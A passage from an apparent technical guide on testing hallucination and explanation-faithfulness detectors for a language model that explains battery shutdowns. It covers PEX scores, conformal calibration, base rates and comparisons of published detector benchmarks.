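Their measure, *PEX* (Prediction-EXplanation consistency), compares the odds of the answer with and without the explanation. For question q, answer a, opposite answer ¬a and explanation e,

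C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)].

If reading the explanation raises the model's probability of "heat" from 0.60 to 0.90, the score is ln 9 − ln 1.5 = 1.79. Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

They applied the measure to three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that they had trained to spot fake hotel and product reviews. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations scored below 0. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a model can still strongly favour an answer after an explanation lowers its probability. For example, an explanation that lowers the probability of heat from 0.95 to 0.90 scores −0.75. The trained models had F1 scores of about 94% and were probably very sure of many answers, which left the explanations little room to raise the odds.

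Zhao and Daumé then sampled 80 explanations for each review and used direct preference optimization to train the models to favor the high-scoring ones. This raised the average PEX score for all three models, though for Mistral on the hotel reviews it stayed below zero. To see whether faithfulness also improved, they taught a second copy of each model to imitate the first from 10 or 20 answers with explanations, and tested it on new reviews without explanations. Imitation scores were 1.5 to 9.7 points higher when the copies learned from the improved explanations than from the earlier ones. The test evaluates a whole set of explanations, so it can't show which individual ones are faithful.

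A high PEX score is also compatible with an invented reason. The hot cell strongly supports "overheating", so citing it could score well even if the note had determined the answer. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, address this gap by comparing which parts of the prompt influenced the answer with which parts influenced the explanation. One way to estimate influence is to hide random words in the prompt and measure how the probability of the output changes. They rank the words by influence on each output and compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

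ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and m is the number of words. As a simplified example, suppose the prompt has four parts. For the answer, their order of influence is the note, the temperature, the fan and the relay. For the explanation, it is the temperature, the fan, the relay and the note. The differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The low value reveals that the explanation largely ignores what drove the answer.

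Admoni and colleagues computed such scores for about 428,000 explanations by two small Llama models. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the best of five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. With a gradient-based estimate of influence, the same averages were 0.49 and 0.34. Training the models towards the higher-scoring explanations improved the scores, including on other datasets, without making the answers less accurate. But training with one estimate of influence did not improve scores under the other, so it may have fitted the models to the measure as much as it made their explanations more faithful.

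Neither the PEX measure nor this correlation tests for truth. In the study by Admoni and colleagues, the average correlation differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers.

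## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

Published scores are a poor guide to how well a consistency check will work on battery reports, because small choices in a test can change the result. Two studies ran semantic entropy on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini label the answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) drew five samples per question, left out refusals, and reported an AUROC of 0.71. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) drew ten samples, counted refusals as hallucinations, and reported 0.83. The engineer therefore needs to test the check on explanations from their own model and documents.

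### Building the test set

The engineer can start with a few hundred past shutdowns whose causes technicians have confirmed. The model explains each one using the same prompts and settings as in actual use. People then split the explanations into claims and label each claim twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether the documents support it. If a faulty sensor put a false temperature in the log, a single "hallucination" label would not show whether a source check was wrong to accept it.

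A random sample may contain few examples of an important error, so the engineer should add some on purpose.

| Case | Battery example | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable error | An overvoltage in 3 of 20 samples | Sample the same shutdown repeatedly |
| Persistent error | An overvoltage in all 20 samples | Keep errors that survive every rewording and shuffle |
| Omission | "The controller opened the relay", with no mention of heat | Delete a needed fact from a sound explanation |
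| Reversal | The relay opens before the fan stops | Swap an order or a cause, or add a "not" |
| Sound paraphrase | E3, which is correct but in fresh words | Ask people to restate a sound explanation |

As in the two-by-two audit, reversals should share about as much wording with the original as paraphrases do. The results should report edited cases separately, since a detector that finds inserted errors may miss the ones the model makes itself.

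Automatic labels save time but can distort the result. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral 7B's answers when they were labelled by word overlap with a reference, but only 0.584 when they were labelled by GPT-4o mini. Three people also labelled 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for word overlap. A model can therefore propose labels, but people should check a sample of them.

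The engineer needs separate data for setting the threshold and testing the detector. All explanations of one shutdown belong in the same set, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the incident. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends a stricter separation, with tuning on one dataset and testing on another. The engineer could set the threshold on battery faults edited by one person and test it on charger faults edited by someone else. One successful transfer is not enough, because *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors could transfer between programming, mathematics and medicine, but not always equally well in both directions.

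A detector can perform worse on a new topic even when one measure of its performance stays the same. In *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o checked biographies and solutions to 998 competition mathematics problems against further samples. Its AUC-PR for finding wrong items was 0.94 on both, but guessing would have scored about 0.73 on the biographies and 0.86 on the mathematics, because so many items were wrong. Its AUC-PR for recognising correct items fell from 0.74 on the biographies to 0.24 on the mathematics, where guessing would have scored 0.27 and 0.14 respectively.

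The test set also needs enough examples of each type of error. If the detector catches 80 of 100 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If only ten of those hallucinations are persistent errors and it catches eight, the interval for persistent errors runs from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold that catches a chosen share of hallucinations, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Sinha used a version that needs only the scores of known hallucinations. With one correction, explained below, it works like this:

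1. Choose the share of hallucinations that the detector may miss, α, such as 5%.
2. Score n known hallucinations, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate α(n + 1), round it down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off.
4. Flag every new explanation that scores at or above the cut-off.

With 99 known hallucinations and α = 0.05, k is 5. If a new hallucination comes from the same process as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It escapes only if it takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5%. A tie with the cut-off counts as a flag, so ties can only reduce the misses. The guarantee is

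P(score ≥ cut-off | the explanation is hallucinated) ≥ 1 − α.

Sinha rounds α(n + 1) up instead of down. With 600 hallucinations, rounding up gives k = 31 and a miss rate of 31/601 = 5.16%, slightly over the 5% limit, while rounding down gives 4.99%. With fewer than 19 hallucinations, rounding down gives k = 0, and the engineer can guarantee a 95% catch rate only by flagging everything.

The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 hallucinations in each set, the true miss rate varies between sets around 5%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 600, the standard deviation falls to under one point.

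The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the scores of the old hallucinations and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that updating the system breaks this assumption, as does choosing hard test cases after looking at the calibration data. It recommends recalibrating after an update.

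*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on classifying emails, calibrates on legitimate emails to cap the false positive rate at α. It shows that if the distribution of legitimate emails then shifts by a total variation distance of ε, the false positive rate can rise to at most α + ε. The same reasoning applies to a cap on missed hallucinations, so with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.10 the miss rate could reach 15%. The engineer therefore needs one test set from the same source as the calibration data, to check that the procedure works as intended, and another with different authors and topics, to measure how well the cap holds when the distribution shifts.

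The guarantee doesn't limit how many sound explanations the detector flags. A detector that gives every explanation a score of 0.5 would have a cut-off of 0.5, so it would flag everything and meet the guarantee by catching every hallucination. Sinha's check came close to this on HaluEval, where it still flagged 90% of sound answers after Sinha lowered the target catch rate to 80%.

A related method can fail in the opposite way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filters that delete doubtful claims until everything left is true with a chosen probability. An answer with no claims left counts as factual, so a filter can meet a strict target by returning an empty answer. They also found that the guarantee did not hold when the test data differed from the calibration data or contained distractors.

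To limit false positives as well, the engineer can repeat the procedure with 99 sound explanations and take the fifth-highest score as a second cut-off. At most 5% of new sound explanations should score above it. If this cut-off is lower than the one for hallucinations, the hallucination cut-off meets both targets. Otherwise, explanations that score between the two cut-offs are ambiguous, and a person could review them.

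### How many of the flags are right

Researchers often report AUROC because it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* gives this reason for choosing it. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but someone who has to read the flagged explanations needs to know what share of the flags are correct, and that depends on how common hallucinations are.

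Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are hallucinated, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 20%. It flags 80 hallucinated explanations and 180 of the 900 sound ones, so only 31% of its 260 flags are correct. Of the 740 explanations that pass, 20 (2.7%) are hallucinated.

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.88, which is better than most of those in published comparisons. In general, if π is the share of explanations that are hallucinated, t the catch rate and f the false positive rate,

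share of flags that are right = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how common hallucinations are.

| Hallucinated, out of 1,000 | Flagged | Flags that are right | Hallucinated among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 260 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 212 | 8% | 0.5% |

Balanced accuracy is 80% in every row, so it doesn't show the difference either. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in medical images, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a detector is when the condition is rare.

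A stricter detector may suit a busy engineer better. Sinha's GPT-4o mini judge caught 67% of hallucinations with a 7% false positive rate. If those rates held for the 1,000 explanations with 100 hallucinations, the judge would flag 130 explanations, and 52% of those flags would be right. Of the 870 explanations that passed, 33 would be hallucinated. The engineer would read half as many explanations but miss 13 more hallucinations. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm.

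A test set with many added errors does not show how common errors are in actual use. The engineer can estimate that rate from a random sample of unedited explanations and put it into the formula.

### The HalluScan comparison

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers. Four models, ranging from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions and 50 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Each method's added compute is the number of extra passes through the language model.

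| Method | AUROC | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation, where the model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 5 |
| Self-consistency, the overlap of claims between samples | 0.638 | 5 |
| Entailment model | 0.584 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 5 |
| Judge model | 0.510 | Not stated |
| Web and document search with an entailment model | 0.454 | 0 |

The compute figures are hard to rely on. The figure of zero for the entailment method leaves out the language model used to extract the claims. Cherif describes self-evaluation as rating one response, so it is unclear why it needs five passes.

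A more serious problem is that the AUROCs pool datasets with very different hallucination rates. Cherif's automatic labels classify 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge answers as hallucinated, compared with 74% for Natural Questions and 93% for TruthfulQA. A rule that used only the question's dataset would have an AUROC of 0.91, far above every method in the table. The pooled figures therefore partly reflect how each score happens to vary between datasets.

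Within datasets, the ranking is less clear. On TruthfulQA, self-evaluation scored 0.71 and self-consistency scored 0.68. On Natural Questions, they scored 0.56 and 0.64. Cherif found no significant difference between the two methods across models and datasets. Self-consistency reached 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, but there were only five errors, all from SmolLM2. A rule based only on whether an answer came from SmolLM2 would have scored 0.88. On SmolLM2's answers alone, self-consistency scored 0.78.

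Cherif also reversed the scores of the bottom three methods after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Semantic entropy and the judge are close to chance in either direction. The reversal seems to have made the search method's pooled result worse, since its AUROC was 0.454 after reversal and would have been 0.546 before. A developer should choose the direction of a score on the calibration data and keep it fixed for the test.

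The benchmark shows how badly a threshold can transfer. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 score of 0.82 on Natural Questions but 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Even the higher score is unimpressive, because flagging every answer would have scored 0.85 on Natural Questions (and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge).

### Baselines and their costs

A consistency check is worth the extra computation only if it beats simpler methods on the same explanations. The simplest is to measure length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the spread of answer lengths across ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral 7B, the average length scored 0.713 and semantic entropy 0.732. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so a detector that barely beats length may be measuring little besides length. The engineer can test for this by checking whether the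 detector still separates sound explanations from hallucinated ones of similar length.

Another baseline is a single judge model that reads the log and the explanation once. It should be a current model, and it needs testing like any other detector. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models as judges of real conversations and found that their performance differed greatly and was unsatisfactory overall.

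When source documents are available, the engineer should also check each claim against them with an entailment model. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat language models at scoring claims while using less than a hundredth of the computation. If adding a consistency check doesn't improve detection over the entailment model alone, the extra samples are wasted.

Li and colleagues timed detectors with Llama 3.2 3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. They drew five extra samples for the methods that need them. *Perplexity*, the first row below, measures how improbable the tokens of an answer are, based on the probabilities the model assigned to them.

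| Detector | AUROC | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 4.5 |
| Model states its confidence | 0.577 | 10.9 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.748 | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.770 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.644 | 444 |
| Entropy of sampled answers, adjusted for length | 0.815 | 435 |

SelfCheckGPT took almost 100 times as long as perplexity for about the same accuracy. Length-adjusted entropy also took longer, but it gained four points. SAR had an AUROC of 0.848 and a listed time of 5.1 seconds, but it also needs five samples, so that time probably excludes drawing them. Perplexity, length-adjusted entropy and SAR all need access to token probabilities.

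These AUROCs may overstate the performance of weak detectors, because Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score on the test data, so no detector could score below 0.5. The answers were also short, at about 45 tokens per sample. Sampling page-long explanations would take much longer.

### How far results on older models carry over

Most published tests use models well behind current ones. *OpenHalDet* tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, *HalluScan* tested small models such as Qwen2.5, and *SelfCheck-Eval* tested GPT-4o and older or smaller models. All three papers appeared in 2026, but none tested a model released that year. Teofili and colleagues did use Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but they measured how its explanations changed with the prompt, not how well a detector found its errors.

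Results can change a lot even between related models. Li and colleagues ran the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with both Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. Its AUROC was lower for the larger model on five of them, falling from 0.92 to 0.72 on TriviaQA, and higher on the two sets of programming tasks. The models differ in version as well as size, so the comparison can't show which caused the changes, but it is a good reason not to assume that an AUROC or a threshold from one model will hold for another.

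Better models can also make a detector less useful without changing its AUROC. If an upgrade reduces hallucinations from 100 to 20 per 1,000 explanations, the share of flags that are correct in the earlier example falls from 31% to 8%. Results on larger models suggest that the remaining errors may be mostly persistent ones. If so, a check based on agreement will also catch a smaller share of them.

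The base-rate formula holds for any model and detector, but after a model upgrade the engineer has to remeasure everything that depends on the distribution of scores. The engineer can reuse the shutdowns and their confirmed causes, but the new model has to write new explanations, and people have to label the claims in them.
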